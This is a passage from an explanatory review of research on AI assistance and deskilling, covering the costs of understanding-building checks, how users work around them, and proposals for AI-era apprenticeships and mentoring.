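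There also appears to be no trial of regular AI-free work for employees who use language models. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between work with and without AI but does not test this.

### Costs and workarounds

Remedies that build understanding usually take time and can annoy people, as the Explanation Gate did, and annoyed people can often switch to another tool. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* tested four versions of an AI assistant with 132 programming students. Students rated the version that asked Socratic questions and could see their code 3.5 out of 5 for helping them complete the tasks, and rated the other three between 4.1 and 4.3. Seven of the 30 students using that Socratic version (23%) turned to another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, though the difference could be due to chance. A student whose Socratic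 assistant could not see the code complained that it kept answering questions with more questions.

People can also game a check without leaving the tool. Some users of the Explanation Gate seem to have passed with empty explanations, and a developer at work could have another AI write the explanations. An unannounced conversation with a colleague would be harder to fake, but it takes two people's time.

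The evidence is mixed on who benefits most from slower help. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* describes a study by Tran and colleagues in which slow, Socratic help produced larger learning gains, particularly for students who knew less at the start. More advanced students at first learned more from faster help, but they retained less of what they learned. But *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the AI. These findings could both be true if hints help beginners who can act on them but frustrate the rest.

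Checks should depend on how well someone knows the code, not on their job title. Ginac would require anyone new to a codebase, even a veteran, to work out and defend a change without AI before using AI to write code for that part of the system. This would spare an expert from explaining code she already understands, but would still apply to her in her first month on an unfamiliar system.

### Rebuilding apprenticeship

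These remedies assume that people have work to practise on. Yu and Moon conclude from their interviews that juniors cannot solve this problem alone. AI has become normal in university classrooms, so a student who avoids it may fall behind classmates who don't. Yu and Moon call for changes in teaching, workplaces and how employers judge juniors, but have not tested any of them.

Rousse and Scapini propose an "AI-calibrated apprenticeship", in which novices learn with AI under a human mentor. Firms would reserve some roles for novices and give them limited assignments with real consequences. A novice accountant would reconcile some accounts by hand, enough to recognise when something looked wrong. She would compare the AI's work with known examples, hear from a mentor why it was or wasn't good enough, and practise finding the cause of its failures instead of just accepting a correction. Firms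 would also keep shared collections of AI failures for training.

Practice at diagnosis is the most promising part of this proposal, because it trains the ability that fragile experts lack. Rousse and Scapini call their proposal exploratory, and nobody appears to have tested it. The collections of failures would also need regular updates, because a novice who studied only a 2024 model's mistakes would learn to look for errors that newer models rarely make.

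Competition for good staff could leave beginners with less of this practice, even though they need it most. In a theoretical model by Singh and colleagues, a firm decides how much hands-on work to give people who are less productive than its AI. If the firm only wants someone to take over when the AI fails, it gives the most hands-on work to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn. If workers can easily move to a rival, the firm may give more to the more skilled, because jobs that build valuable skills attract them most.

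An apprenticeship also needs mentors who understand the current system. If experienced engineers have stopped working out changes themselves, a firm may have to give them regular practice too before asking them to teach.
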